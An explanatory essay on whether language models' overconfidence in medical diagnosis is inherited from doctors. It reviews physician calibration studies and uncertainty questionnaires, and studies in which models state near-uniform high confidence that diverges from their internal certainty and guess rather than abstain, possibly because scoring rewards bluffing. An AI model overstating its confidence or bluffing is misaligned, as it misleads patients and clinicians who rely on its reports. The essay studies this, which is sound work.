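# Do language models inherit human experts' reluctance to admit uncertainty?

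## What admitting uncertainty means for a doctor and for a language model

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of writing and uses them to produce text. Language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which both doctors and patients use for medical questions. The models often answer with more confidence than their accuracy warrants, and so do many doctors. Models learn from experts' writing and from human ratings, so they may have picked up this overconfidence from people. It may also have another cause, which would require a different remedy.

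*Crushing Chest Pain* (Graber, 2004) describes a 62-year-old woman who came to an emergency department after twelve hours of crushing chest pain. The doctors treated her for an acute coronary syndrome (blocked blood flow to the heart) and gave her heparin, which stops blood from clotting. The cardiac unit accepted the diagnosis without rethinking it. Seven hours after admission, her blood pressure fell. The team looked at her chest X-ray again and found signs of an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery), but she died in the operating room.

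Graber works out how sure the doctors should have been. Coronary syndromes account for about 24% of emergency patients with chest or back pain, which is odds of roughly 1 to 3. The word "crushing" at most doubles those odds. Her electrocardiogram showed no signs of a heart attack, which multiplies the odds by 0.3 or less. The result is odds of at most 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%. Graber considers the coronary diagnosis a reasonable first guess, but by these numbers it was probably wrong.

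Cerrato and Halamka (2023), in *When Physicians Go Head-to-Head with Large Language Models*, put much the same puzzle to GPT-4, at that time OpenAI's newest model. Their patient was a 59-year-old man with sudden chest pain running into his left leg and a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. GPT-4 answered that this was a potential heart attack, and it explained the leg away by calling such pain a common symptom of one. It isn't. The man had an aortic dissection, and the tear ran far enough down the aorta to account for the leg. GPT-4 did add that only a health professional could make a definitive diagnosis, but nothing in that warning pointed to the symptom that didn't fit. (The man's real doctors got it right. The leg pain bothered them enough that they held off on treatment.)

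Models much newer than GPT-4 have the same habit. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 250 medical exam questions and told five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, that they could decline to answer. The models still picked a wrong option on 55% to 81% of the questions. Handler and colleagues call this premature closure, which is also Graber's term for what happens when doctors stop thinking once they have a diagnosis.

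Giving both errors the same name doesn't show that they have the same cause. Coronary syndromes are about 80 times as common as aortic dissections among these patients, according to Graber's figures. A doctor who learns from treating patients and a model that learns from text about them will therefore both tend to favour a coronary diagnosis. That alone could produce both errors, even if the model inherited nothing from doctors' attitudes to doubt.

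### Being unsure, knowing it and saying it

The phrase "reluctance to admit uncertainty" covers three things that can fail separately: being unsure, knowing that one is unsure, and saying so. Someone is unsure when more than one answer remains possible. Knowing this requires an accurate sense of how likely one's own answer is to be right. Graber uses the psychologists' term metacognition for this ability to monitor the accuracy of one's own thinking. A doctor can know that a diagnosis is uncertain and still not say so.

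*What's the Trouble?* (Groopman, 2007) describes how Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician in Nova Scotia, examined a fit forest ranger in his early forties who had chest pain. Every test came back normal. Croskerry told him, "My suspicion that this is coming from your heart is about zero," and sent him home. The next day the ranger had a heart attack, which he survived. Croskerry had said what he believed, so urging him to be more candid would have achieved nothing. He had almost no doubt because the man looked so healthy. He should have had more, since by his own later account an electrocardiogram misses half of all cases of the condition the ranger had. In the strict sense, a doctor is reluctant to admit uncertainty only if he has doubts he doesn't disclose, as when he privately puts the risk at one in five but still says "about zero."

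Researchers can measure a language model's stated confidence and its internal confidence separately. Stated confidence is what the model outputs when asked how sure it is. To measure internal confidence, *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) converts the raw scores that a model assigns to the answer letters A, B, C and D into probabilities that add up to one, and uses the probability of the chosen letter. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) instead puts each question to a model fifteen times, shifting the patient's age by a few days each time, and counts how often the answers agree.

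A model's stated confidence can differ from its internal certainty. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a study of how models respond when simulated patients push back, the models rated almost every leading diagnosis 4 or 5 out of 5, whatever their internal certainty. The ratings carried some information, since the models abandoned diagnoses rated 5 less often than those rated lower. But most of the variation in internal certainty didn't show up in the ratings a user would see. This gap is the closest thing a model has to reluctance, though calling it that doesn't imply the model has a motive.

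Asking a model for its confidence can require it to both estimate its uncertainty and communicate that estimate. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, distinguish this from communicating an estimate that a separate method produced. When the model does both at once, a bad number could reflect a bad estimate or a bad report of it, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

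Most people express doubt in words. A hedge is a phrase that weakens a claim, such as "I think" or "possibly", and a booster is one that strengthens it, such as "certainly". (Ulmer and colleagues call them weakeners and strengtheners.) Both are imprecise. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. People also hedge to be polite, particularly with someone of higher status, and use boosters to persuade, so a hedge is weak evidence of doubt. Abstention goes further than hedging, because the speaker declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A doctor could avoid every wrong answer by always abstaining, but would then never help anyone.

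### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

A speaker is calibrated when stated confidence matches accuracy: of all the answers given at 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. Overconfidence means that average confidence exceeds average accuracy. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and confidence in each group, ignore its sign, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

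ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

Suppose a doctor makes 200 diagnoses, 100 at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%. The doctor gets 60 of the first group right and 55 of the second. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 30 points in the first group and 5 points in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is (0.5 × 0.30) + (0.5 × 0.05) = 0.175. The doctor's average confidence is 75% and average accuracy is 57.5%, so the doctor is overconfident by the same 17.5 points.

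The two figures agree here only because the doctor is overconfident in both groups. An average can hide overconfidence in some answers and underconfidence in others. If 90 of the second hundred had been correct, average accuracy would have been 75%, equal to average confidence. The doctor's average overconfidence would then have been zero, but the ECE would have risen to 0.30.

Neither figure measures discrimination, which is how much higher confidence is on correct answers than on wrong ones. In the original example, the doctor's average confidence is 75.7% on the 115 correct diagnoses and 74.1% on the 85 wrong ones. The difference is about 1.6 percentage points, so the doctor's confidence barely helps a patient tell a correct diagnosis from a wrong one.

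Good calibration doesn't guarantee any discrimination between right and wrong answers. A doctor who is right 70% of the time and attaches "70% sure" to every diagnosis has an ECE of zero. But patients can't learn from that number whether their own diagnosis is among the 30% that are wrong, and a hospital using it to choose cases for a second opinion would have to send all of them or none.

Real systems come close to reporting the same confidence for every case, without being well calibrated. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) reports that on 318 skin cases, three models gave their top diagnosis an average confidence of 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5. This average barely changed between cases that dermatologists found easy and cases that they found hard. A rule that refers patients to a human when the model reports low confidence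 would therefore miss the hard cases it is meant to catch.

Overconfidence is a much less serious fault than always stating the same confidence, provided the stated confidence still differs between correct and wrong answers. If a model stated 95% on every correct answer and 85% on every wrong one, it would be wildly overconfident on the wrong ones, but anyone who spotted the pattern could read "85%" as "wrong". A number that never changes can't be reinterpreted this way because it is the same for correct and wrong answers.

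Not all models are overconfident, so whatever causes overconfidence doesn't affect them all equally. Tahermazandarani and colleagues gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and GPT-5's stated confidence was slightly below its accuracy of 82% to 84%.

### How developers make a language model

Whether a language model could pick up a human habit depends on what it is trained on and when. Developers use different methods, but most assistants go through some version of four kinds of training.

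In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers break an enormous collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Over many repetitions, the model learns grammar, a great deal of medicine, and how often writers put "probably" before a diagnosis. The resulting model continues text well but doesn't yet behave like an assistant.

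Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers collect example answers, written by people or other models, and train the model to predict them token by token, as in pretraining. If the examples are crisp and never include "I don't know", the model learns to write that way.

Next come people's choices. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. They commonly fit it so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

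probability that the rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. So if raters tended to favour the more confident of two otherwise equal answers, the reward model could learn that preference and apply it to the new answers, most of which no human looks at.

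The last kind of training uses answers that a program can check. The model attempts a maths problem, a piece of code or an exam question with a known solution, the program marks the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The marks don't depend on anyone's taste in tone, but a person still decided how many points "I don't know" would earn.

### What inheritance would require

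Inheritance here means that a model picks up a human trait from the text or ratings it trains on. Models inherited their overconfidence from people only if four things are true.

1. **The human source has the trait.** On this there is at least a start: physicians in *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, for instance, were highly confident in their correct and incorrect diagnoses alike.
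2. **The training signal carries it.** Doctors could be overconfident at the bedside and careful in print. A model that learned only from the print would then have nothing to inherit.
3. **The model shows it.** The trait has to appear in the model in the same form. A model that is unsure inside and sure in its wording has a different problem from Croskerry's.
4. **Changing the signal changes the model.** If developers train on text with more hedges, or on ratings that reward candour, the model's behaviour should shift to match.

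The last requirement matters most, because without it we would have only a resemblance between models and doctors, and resemblances are easy to find. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) had 32 models work through blood-cancer cases, requesting each piece of information. The models often stopped asking too early and held on to early mistakes. Braitsch and colleagues note that novice clinicians fail in the same ways, and find this striking because models share "no developmental pathway" with them. That seems too strong, given that the training text includes so much of what clinicians have written. They also suggest that training mostly on complete case descriptions, in which nobody has to ask for a test, may make the problem worse. If so, models would be learning a bad habit from text whose writers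 did not necessarily have it.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that models usually state a confidence between 80 and 100, often in multiples of five. People also round to fives, and models probably copied the habit from them, since it has no other obvious source. But a model could copy the rounding from people and get its high confidence from somewhere else.

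A model might sound too sure because the experts who write medical text dislike admitting doubt, or because the raters who choose between answers dislike reading it. These are mostly different people, and only in the first case would the model have inherited the experts' reluctance.

The main rival explanation, from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), is that models guess because most tests give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, which is also why students bluff in exams. If this is right, models would still bluff even if every doctor whose writing went into the training text had been candid about doubt.

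## How well doctors' confidence tracks their accuracy

Language models can have inherited overconfidence from doctors only if doctors are overconfident. In 2013 the cognitive psychologist Ashley Meyer, the patient-safety researcher Hardeep Singh and their colleagues tested 118 general internists from across the United States. Each doctor diagnosed two easier and two harder written cases. They received each case in four parts: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and the definitive test result. After each part, the doctors listed one to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before seeing the definitive result, they also said what further help they would want, such as more tests, a colleague's opinion or a reference book.

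*Bold and Wrong*, a podcast from CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, describes two of the patients. One of the easier cases was a 60-year-old man with three weeks of cramping abdominal pain, anaemia, weight loss and hidden blood in his stool. One of the harder cases was a 68-year-old man with fever, fatigue, aching joints and shoulders that hurt when he raised his arms, but no swelling.

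The doctors got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence was 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones. Accuracy fell by almost 50 percentage points, while confidence fell by less than one point. If 7.2 out of 10 means 72%, the doctors were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and about 58 on the harder ones.

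That reading is only approximate. A doctor who picks 6 may mean "fairly sure" rather than "I'd be right on six such cases in ten". Meyer says in the podcast that rating their own confidence may not come naturally to doctors. They may also be rating something other than the diagnosis. For *My confidence in the diagnosis is low* (2026), Sloane, Matin and colleagues interviewed 20 physicians from 16 hospitals and found that they could be highly confident in their approach to a patient while quite unsure of the diagnosis. With only two cases at each level of difficulty, a different pair might also have produced a very different gap. But whatever the doctors meant by a 6 or a 7, they gave nearly the same rating to cases they got right half the time and to cases they almost always got wrong.

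The higher the doctors rated their confidence, the fewer extra tests they requested. Singh concludes that "when physicians most needed help, they actually didn't seek it out." This is a little too strong, since the doctors did ask for more reference material on the harder cases.

### An earlier study that found more underconfidence

Eight years before Meyer's study, Charles Friedman of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. They gave nine difficult cases each to 72 senior medical students, 72 residents (qualified doctors still training in a specialty) and 72 faculty physicians. The case descriptions often left out the scan or biopsy that would have revealed the diagnosis. According to Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct* (2005), the team asked participants to rate from 1 to 4 whether they would seek further help, and used that as a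 stand-in for confidence.

Faculty were right in 50% of cases and residents in 44%. Based on figures in Today's Hospitalist, out of every 100 cases, faculty were right and confident in about 27, right but doubtful in 23, wrong but confident in 13, and wrong and doubtful in 37. They were therefore confident less often (about 40 cases) than they were right (50). Their confidence was still somewhat informative, since their diagnoses were right about 68% of the time when they were confident and 38% when they weren't. The same calculation for residents gives 59% and 35%.

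The students correctly judged whether their own answers were right in 78% of cases, compared with 64% for faculty. But the students' answers were right only about a quarter of the time, so a student who distrusted every answer would have scored about 74%, only slightly below their actual result. Friedman's explanation is that the students knew the cases were far too hard for them.

Friedman and Meyer probably disagree partly because they measured confidence differently. A careful doctor who is 80% sure of a diagnosis may still want a second opinion. Friedman's method would class that doctor as doubtful and, if the diagnosis was right, as underconfident. Even so, the faculty felt no need for help in about a quarter of the cases they got wrong. These cases worry Friedman most, because a doctor who sees no problem has no reason to look anything up.

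### Why doctors seldom find out that they were wrong

Berner and Graber (2008) reviewed the evidence in *Overconfidence as a cause of diagnostic error in medicine* and argued that doctors generally underestimate how likely their diagnoses are to be wrong. They put the rate of diagnostic error at up to 15%. In a passage quoted in CBS News' *Overconfident Docs Need Dose of Reality*, they write that many clinicians find it "inconceivable" that their own rate could be that high, and attribute errors to less skilled or less careful colleagues.

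One proposed explanation is that doctors can become overconfident without being vain, because they often don't learn that a diagnosis was wrong. A misdiagnosed patient who is treated and sent home may recover anyway, go to a different hospital, or never call. Suppose a doctor makes 1,000 diagnoses a year and gets 150 wrong, but hears about only one mistake in ten. That doctor will know of 15 errors and could reasonably conclude that the error rate is 1.5% rather than 15%.

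In 1980 four doctors wrongly told Paul Mongerson that he had pancreatic cancer. He cancelled the operation two days beforehand, after a fifth doctor agreed with him that he didn't have the disease. Mongerson, a retired engineer, told the health site WebMD, in an article CBS News carried, that doctors suffer badly when they discover a mistake, but "the problem is, they don't normally find out." The physician Gordon Schiff lists reasons they don't: lack of time, care split between institutions, symptoms that never get a clear diagnosis, and defensiveness about criticism from peers.

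Meyer contrasts doctors with weather forecasters, who learn every day whether it rained. If doctors are overconfident because they lack such feedback, supplying it should help, but the results so far are mixed. *Impact of performance and information feedback* cites one experiment in which feedback on performance improved calibration on easy clinical cases and another in which it made no difference on hard ones. Missing feedback is therefore a good explanation for why doctors don't correct their overconfidence, but a weaker one for why they are sure of a hard diagnosis to begin with.

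Berner adds that doctors often misdiagnose cases they regard as routine, because they ask for help with the ones they find hard. This is compatible with Meyer's result, in which the hard cases were those that most doctors got wrong. Such a case can still feel easy to the doctor who misdiagnoses it. The case of Croskerry's forest ranger was hard in this sense, because he looked healthy and his tests were normal.

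### How consistent the evidence is

*Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, is the broadest recent survey of this research. It covers 77 studies that asked clinicians how confident they were in a diagnosis. Only 33 of these analysed calibration, or how well confidence matched accuracy. Another 20 had no measure of accuracy, mostly because there was no established right answer to check against, and the remaining 24 measured both but did not compare them. Across the 33 calibration studies, confidence often did not match accuracy, with overconfidence particularly on complex cases and underconfidence particularly among trainees. Aiyer and colleagues did not grade the studies for quality, and more than half of the 77 had fewer than 100 participants.

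The studies also measure calibration in different ways. Thirteen subtracted accuracy from confidence, which gives overconfidence. Eleven compared confidence on correct and incorrect diagnoses, which gives discrimination. Thirteen looked for a correlation between confidence and accuracy. Two teams could therefore study the same people and reach opposite conclusions. Some studies also let doctors list several diagnoses. If the right answer counts wherever it appears on the list, a longer list raises the accuracy score without better judgement.

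Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ metacognition in medical decision-making*, set out to measure overconfidence and discrimination separately. They asked 52 French emergency physicians, general practitioners and neurologists whether each of 60 patients with acute headaches needed investigation within 24 hours. Half the descriptions contained at least one recognised warning sign, such as a stiff neck. The confidence scale ran from "I make my decision randomly", which the researchers recorded as 50%, to complete certainty at 100%, which leaves little doubt about what a rating means.

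The doctors were right 78.6% of the time, but their average confidence was 87.5%. They were overconfident by about 9 points on average, and 46 of the 52 doctors were overconfident to some degree. Their confidence only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, as the median doctor was 4 points more confident when right. On a typical description of a patient with a single warning sign, only 58% of the doctors chose correctly, compared with about 87% when there were no warning signs or several, yet average confidence did not differ significantly between these cases. The doctors were also slightly more confident when they missed an urgent case, which is usually the worse mistake, than when they raised a false alarm.

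Experience seems to improve discrimination more reliably than it reduces overconfidence. *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (Helm, Baroz and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly 70 medical students, dermatology residents and board-certified dermatologists on 50 photographs of skin conditions. Students were overconfident by 14.8 points, residents by 5.5 and certified dermatologists by 6.3. The researchers measured discrimination with a correlation called gamma, which compares pairs of one correct and one incorrect diagnosis that the same person rated with different confidence. Gamma is the share of pairs in which the correct diagnosis got the higher rating, minus the share in which the incorrect one did. It averaged 0.07 for students, 0.23 for residents and 0.35 for certified dermatologists. A gamma of 0.35 means that the correct diagnosis got the higher rating in about 68%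 of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the difference in gamma between residents and certified dermatologists could be due to chance, and the study required participants to vary their ratings, which would have excluded anyone who gave every case the same number.

Lakhlifi and colleagues found no effect of seniority or specialty on confidence or discrimination, but with only 15 to 19 doctors in each specialty, they could have missed a small or moderate effect. In other studies, how well confidence tracked accuracy varied with the task. Physicians in the earlier endocrinology study were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* found that internal medicine residents were more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones, by 0.89 standard deviations, a large difference by psychologists'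 standards. Confidence and accuracy also rose together in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, an experiment on ear infections in which the most experienced doctors scored highest on both. Confidence tracked accuracy less closely in *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*. Participants' accuracy on seven cases ranged from 35% to 70%, but their average confidence stayed between 6.1 and 7.2 out of 10.

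### How hard cases can create overconfidence

In many kinds of test, people look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It can arise in two ways even when nobody's judgement is at fault.

The choice of cases can make a well-calibrated doctor look overconfident or underconfident. Suppose 100 patients have identical symptoms, and 80 have disease A while 20 have disease B. A doctor who diagnoses A every time, with 80% confidence, is perfectly calibrated. But if a researcher who wants hard cases picks ten patients with disease B, the doctor gets all ten wrong and looks overconfident by 80 points. On ten "easy" patients with disease A, the same doctor gets all ten right and looks underconfident by 20 points.

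Meyer's harder cases may well have worked like this, since practising internists scored only 5.8% on them. Even the easier pair, at 55.3%, was harder than ordinary practice if doctors there are right at least 85% of the time, as Berner and Graber's figure implies. A doctor who habitually rates their confidence at 7 out of 10 would look badly overconfident on Meyer's cases and somewhat underconfident in ordinary practice.

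The other way is through noise in the ratings. Suppose a doctor's private sense of certainty is exactly right, but random error moves each rating up or down by 20 points, within a scale that runs from 50% to 100%. A diagnosis that deserves 95% gets either 75% or 100%, the top of the scale, and averages 87.5%. A diagnosis that deserves 55% gets either 75% or 50%, the bottom of the scale, and averages 62.5%. The doctor looks underconfident on the easy case and overconfident on the hard one, by 7.5 points each.

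Lakhlifi and colleagues found that doctors were right 78.6% of the time, but their confidence averaged 87.5%. Random errors in the confidence ratings can't easily explain this gap, because they pull averages towards the scale's midpoint of 75% and so should have left average confidence slightly below 78.6%. The choice of cases remains a possible explanation, as the researchers concede that their set may contain too many tricky patients.

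At the end, each doctor also estimated what share of their 60 decisions had been correct. The paper reports that this time the doctors underestimated themselves by about 10 points. If so, overconfidence would depend heavily on how the question is asked. But the published numbers are inconsistent, because the reported median estimate, 83.3%, is higher than the doctors' median accuracy.

A similar caution applies to the finding that the weakest doctors are the most overconfident. In the headache study, a doctor's accuracy barely predicted their average confidence. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so if all doctors are about equally confident, the least accurate will be measured as the most overconfident. Students may likewise look more overconfident than specialists because the same photographs are harder for them.

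For these reasons, 58 points is a poor guide to how overconfident doctors are in general. The 5 to 9 points that qualified doctors showed in the headache and dermatology studies are probably closer to the true figure, though those cases weren't a random sample of patients either. It is more troubling that doctors were only slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, because they can't fix that by lowering every rating.

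Written cases also differ from practice. More than half the studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed used them, and in one study nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper. With a real patient, a doctor can ask another question, order a scan or wait a day. *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* followed residents through 55 real cases. When the residents had suspected the final diagnosis from the start, they rated it "practically certain" about two-thirds of the time, and 93% of all their final diagnoses agreed with the senior physician's. Agreement would hide any mistake that a resident and the senior physician shared, so the residents' confidence may be less well founded than it looks.

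### Being overconfident and hiding doubt

The research on calibration is evidence that doctors are overconfident, but not that they are reluctant to admit doubt. Meyer's internists gave their confidence ratings to researchers, with no patient present, and still averaged 6.4 on cases they nearly always got wrong. They apparently didn't know how doubtful they should have been. A doctor who felt the right amount of doubt but hid it from patients would do very well in a study like Meyer's.

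Other work hints that doctors are reluctant to admit uncertainty. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study that linked higher confidence to less willingness to admit mistakes, and they suggest that clinicians may adjust how sure they sound because colleagues listen more to confident people. But the physicians Sloane and colleagues interviewed talked openly about diagnoses they were unsure of, and coped better with the uncertainty when they trusted their approach. Questionnaires on ambiguity intolerance, the tendency to find unresolved situations threatening, measure discomfort with uncertainty more directly.

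*Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, a survey of 206 anaesthesiology residents, showed the clearest gap between confidence and accuracy. The residents got 80.9% of the questions right but marked only 64.2% of their answers as confident. This isn't strictly a measure of calibration, since someone who is 75% sure of an answer might or might not mark it as confident. Their doubts were well placed, as they were right on 90.8% of the confident answers and 63.3% of the rest. They lacked confidence in more than a third of their answers but chose "I do not know" only 4.4% of the time. They may have disliked admitting ignorance, or they may have noticed that their guesses were usually right.

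## Doctors' discomfort with uncertainty and how it is measured

The evidence that doctors hide doubt comes mainly from observations of them in training and at work, and from questionnaires about how they react to uncertainty.

### The argument that medicine teaches doctors to hide doubt

The sociologist Renée Fox observed students at Cornell University Medical College from 1953 to 1958. According to The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, she also drew on diaries that the students kept. Her 1957 essay "Training for Uncertainty" describes three sources of doubt: a student may not have learned enough, medicine may not have the answer, or the student may be unable to tell whether the problem is, in one student's words, "your fault" or "the fault of the field". Students who can't tell have a reason to keep quiet, since saying "I don't know" might expose a gap that everyone else has filled.

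Fox (1980), in *The Evolution of Medical Uncertainty*, recalled that medical students became better at accepting uncertainty and being candid about it. With patients, though, they also became more inclined to feel and show enough "certitude" to make decisions and to reassure. They often joked about uncertainty. The research physicians Fox had studied earlier on a hospital ward went further and bet on diagnoses, and even on whether a patient would live. These students and physicians were apparently more open about doubt among themselves than with patients.

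Jay Katz, a physician who taught at Yale Law School, took a harsher view in a 1984 article, *Why Doctors Don't Disclose Uncertainty*, and in a book, *The Silent World of Doctor and Patient*. His explanation is partly that for centuries doctors could offer little beyond comfort, and much of their success may have been a placebo effect that depended on their confident authority. Admitting doubt would have weakened the only treatment they had. Modern medicine has treatments that work, so doctors no longer have this reason to hide doubt, but Katz thought the habit had survived. He also gives a psychoanalytic explanation: sick patients want an all-knowing parent, and doctors dread being exposed as something less. The bioethicist L. Syd M Johnson, in a 2004 review of the book, found the psychoanalysis less useful than Katz did, but the historical argument doesn't depend on it.

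Hektoen International (2020), a journal of medical humanities, lists reasons doctors have given for not admitting uncertainty, including the fear of losing credibility and the wish to protect patients from the "mental effects of uncertainty." It also describes a 1991 study by Arborelius and colleagues of how British primary care physicians hid their doubts. One carried out unnecessary examinations "to keep [their] honour", and another made idle conversation to gain time. These doctors knew they were unsure and concealed it, which is reluctance in the strict sense. Such anecdotes show that some doctors conceal uncertainty, but not how common this is.

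*Uncertainty and Medical Authority in the World of Jay Katz* (1988) describes some physicians who were angry about lawyers and regulators and saw Katz's work as part of the problem. Others, typically younger, were eager to put his ideas into practice.

Almost thirty years later, Simpkin and Schwartzstein (2016), in *Tolerating Uncertainty*, still thought that medicine generally suppresses doubt. They write that doctors fear expressing it will make them look ignorant, "so they internalize and mask it." They blame much of this on teaching. Instructors give trainees a few facts and urge them to "put your money down" on a diagnosis, and multiple-choice exams teach students that there is always a right answer. Academic Medicine Blog's *What Does Tolerance for Ambiguity Look Like?* makes a similar point about Step 1, an exam that American medical students spend much of their first two years preparing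 for.

If exams teach doctors to commit to an answer, and exam-style scoring does the same to models, models could have picked up the habit independently rather than from doctors. But *Tolerating Uncertainty* is a short opinion article with no data on how often doctors mask their doubts or whether exams are to blame.

### Four sets of questionnaires

Psychologists were already measuring ambiguity intolerance when Stanley Budner published a general-purpose scale in 1962. People rate its 16 statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement). One statement, quoted in UBC Sauder's *Intolerance of Ambiguity Scale*, is that an expert who gives no definite answer "probably doesn't know too much." Agreeing with it counts as intolerance, while agreeing with another, that complicated problems are more fun than simple ones, counts as tolerance.

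Neither statement is about admitting doubt. The first is about how people judge an expert who won't give a definite answer, so it might tell us more about the people who rate a chatbot's answers than about the doctors whose writing it learned from. The second is about enjoying difficult cases, and a doctor could love those and still never admit to a patient that they were stumped.

Budner's scale also has a reliability problem. The usual measure of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people's answers to the different items rise and fall together. Researchers commonly look for at least 0.7. Hancock, Roberts and colleagues (2014), in *Medical student and junior doctors' tolerance of ambiguity*, give Budner's original figure as 0.49. In its standardised form, alpha depends on just two things, the number of items (k) and the average correlation between pairs of items (r):

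alpha = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 16 items, an alpha of 0.49 implies an average correlation between items of only about 0.06, so a person's answer to one of Budner's items barely helps predict their answer to another.

Gail Geller of Johns Hopkins University and her colleagues adapted Budner's scale for medicine. *Tolerance for ambiguity among medical students* (Geller, Faden and Levine, 1990) reported an alpha of 0.56 for a four-item version. *Measuring Physicians' Tolerance for Ambiguity and Its Relationship to Their Reported Practices* (Geller, Tambor and colleagues, 1993) tested 18 items on 1,140 physicians and kept the best seven, which raised alpha to 0.75. This seven-item version, known as the Tolerance for Ambiguity scale, still measures general temperament, with items such as whether a good task is one where it's always clear what to do and how.

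Martha Gerrity, a physician, took a different approach and asked doctors about uncertainty in their own work. Her 1990 questionnaire, the Physicians' Reactions to Uncertainty scales, had one scale for stress and another for reluctance to disclose uncertainty to others. This two-part structure failed when Gerrity, White and colleagues (1995), in *Physicians' Reactions to Uncertainty*, tested it on 265 internal medicine physicians at Indiana University. The team asked 15 volunteers to sort the items into groups that belonged together, and used the results to build four shorter scales:

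- **Anxiety due to uncertainty** (five items), such as "I usually feel anxious when I am not sure of a diagnosis."
- **Concern about bad outcomes** (three items), such as worrying about malpractice when the diagnosis is unknown.
- **Reluctance to disclose uncertainty to patients** (five items), such as believing that patients would lose confidence in a doctor who shared every doubt.
- **Reluctance to disclose mistakes to physicians** (two items), such as almost never telling colleagues about missed diagnoses.

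Doctors rate each item from 1 to 6. Researchers reverse the ratings for items that express openness and then add up all the ratings, so a five-item scale runs from 5 to 30. The new structure fitted the Indiana answers well, but this is weaker evidence because Gerrity and colleagues had used the same answers to choose it. Pedersen, Jensen and colleagues (2026) provided a better test in *Adaptation and validation of a Danish version of the Physicians' Reactions to Uncertainty Scales*, where the four-part structure fitted acceptably among 116 Danish physicians. When 86 of them answered again about three weeks later, their scores were stable on every scale except the one on disclosing mistakes.

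The newest of the four is TAMSAD, which stands for Tolerance of Ambiguity in Medical Students and Doctors. Hancock and colleagues wanted a scale set in clinical situations that first-year students could also answer. They wrote 49 draft items, tried 41 of them on students and junior doctors in Exeter, and kept 29. Two deal directly with what patients hear. One is "It is important to appear knowledgeable to patients at all times", which counts against tolerance, and the other is about being comfortable acknowledging the limits of one's knowledge to patients. As Hancock and colleagues explain in the published questionnaire, users average the 29 ratings, each from 1 to 5, and convert the average to a score out of 100:

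score = 25 × (average rating − 1)

An average of 3.14 gives a score of 53.5. Moving one step on one item changes the score by less than a point.

TAMSAD's alpha of 0.80 looks like the best of the general scales, but much of it comes from the scale's length. The formula for alpha shows how closely the items on each scale go together:

| Scale | Items | Alpha | Implied average correlation between items |
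|---|---|---|---|
| Budner (1962) | 16 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| Geller (1990) | 4 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Geller (1993) | 7 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Gerrity (1995), reluctance to disclose uncertainty to patients | 5 | 0.76–0.79 | about 0.4 |
| TAMSAD | 29 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

(Gerrity and colleagues give both alphas for their scale in different parts of the paper.) High correlations aren't always good, because asking the same thing repeatedly can produce them. Three of Gerrity's five anxiety items are statements that uncertainty in patient care is disconcerting, makes the doctor uneasy, or often troubles the doctor. Anyone who agrees with one will probably agree with the others.

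### What the scores predict

*Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters* (2000) provides the best evidence that any of these scores relates to what doctors say. Researchers taped 216 patients' visits to 43 physicians at a university-affiliated clinic and counted how often the physicians voiced doubt. Physicians who scored higher on Gerrity's measure of reluctance to disclose uncertainty to patients voiced doubt less often. This is more convincing than a comparison of two questionnaires because it measures what the physicians actually said.

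The same recordings are evidence against the strongest version of Simpkin and Schwartzstein's claim, since the physicians in this clinic expressed uncertainty in 71% of the visits. Some of the other visits may have been routine, with little to be unsure about. However, a doctor who voices one doubt could still be hiding a more important one, and doctors may be more open when they know they are being recorded.

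Doctors who voiced more doubt also gave more information and did more to involve patients in decisions. Their patients asked more questions, were more educated and wanted more information. Some of the doctors' apparent openness may therefore be a response to their patients.

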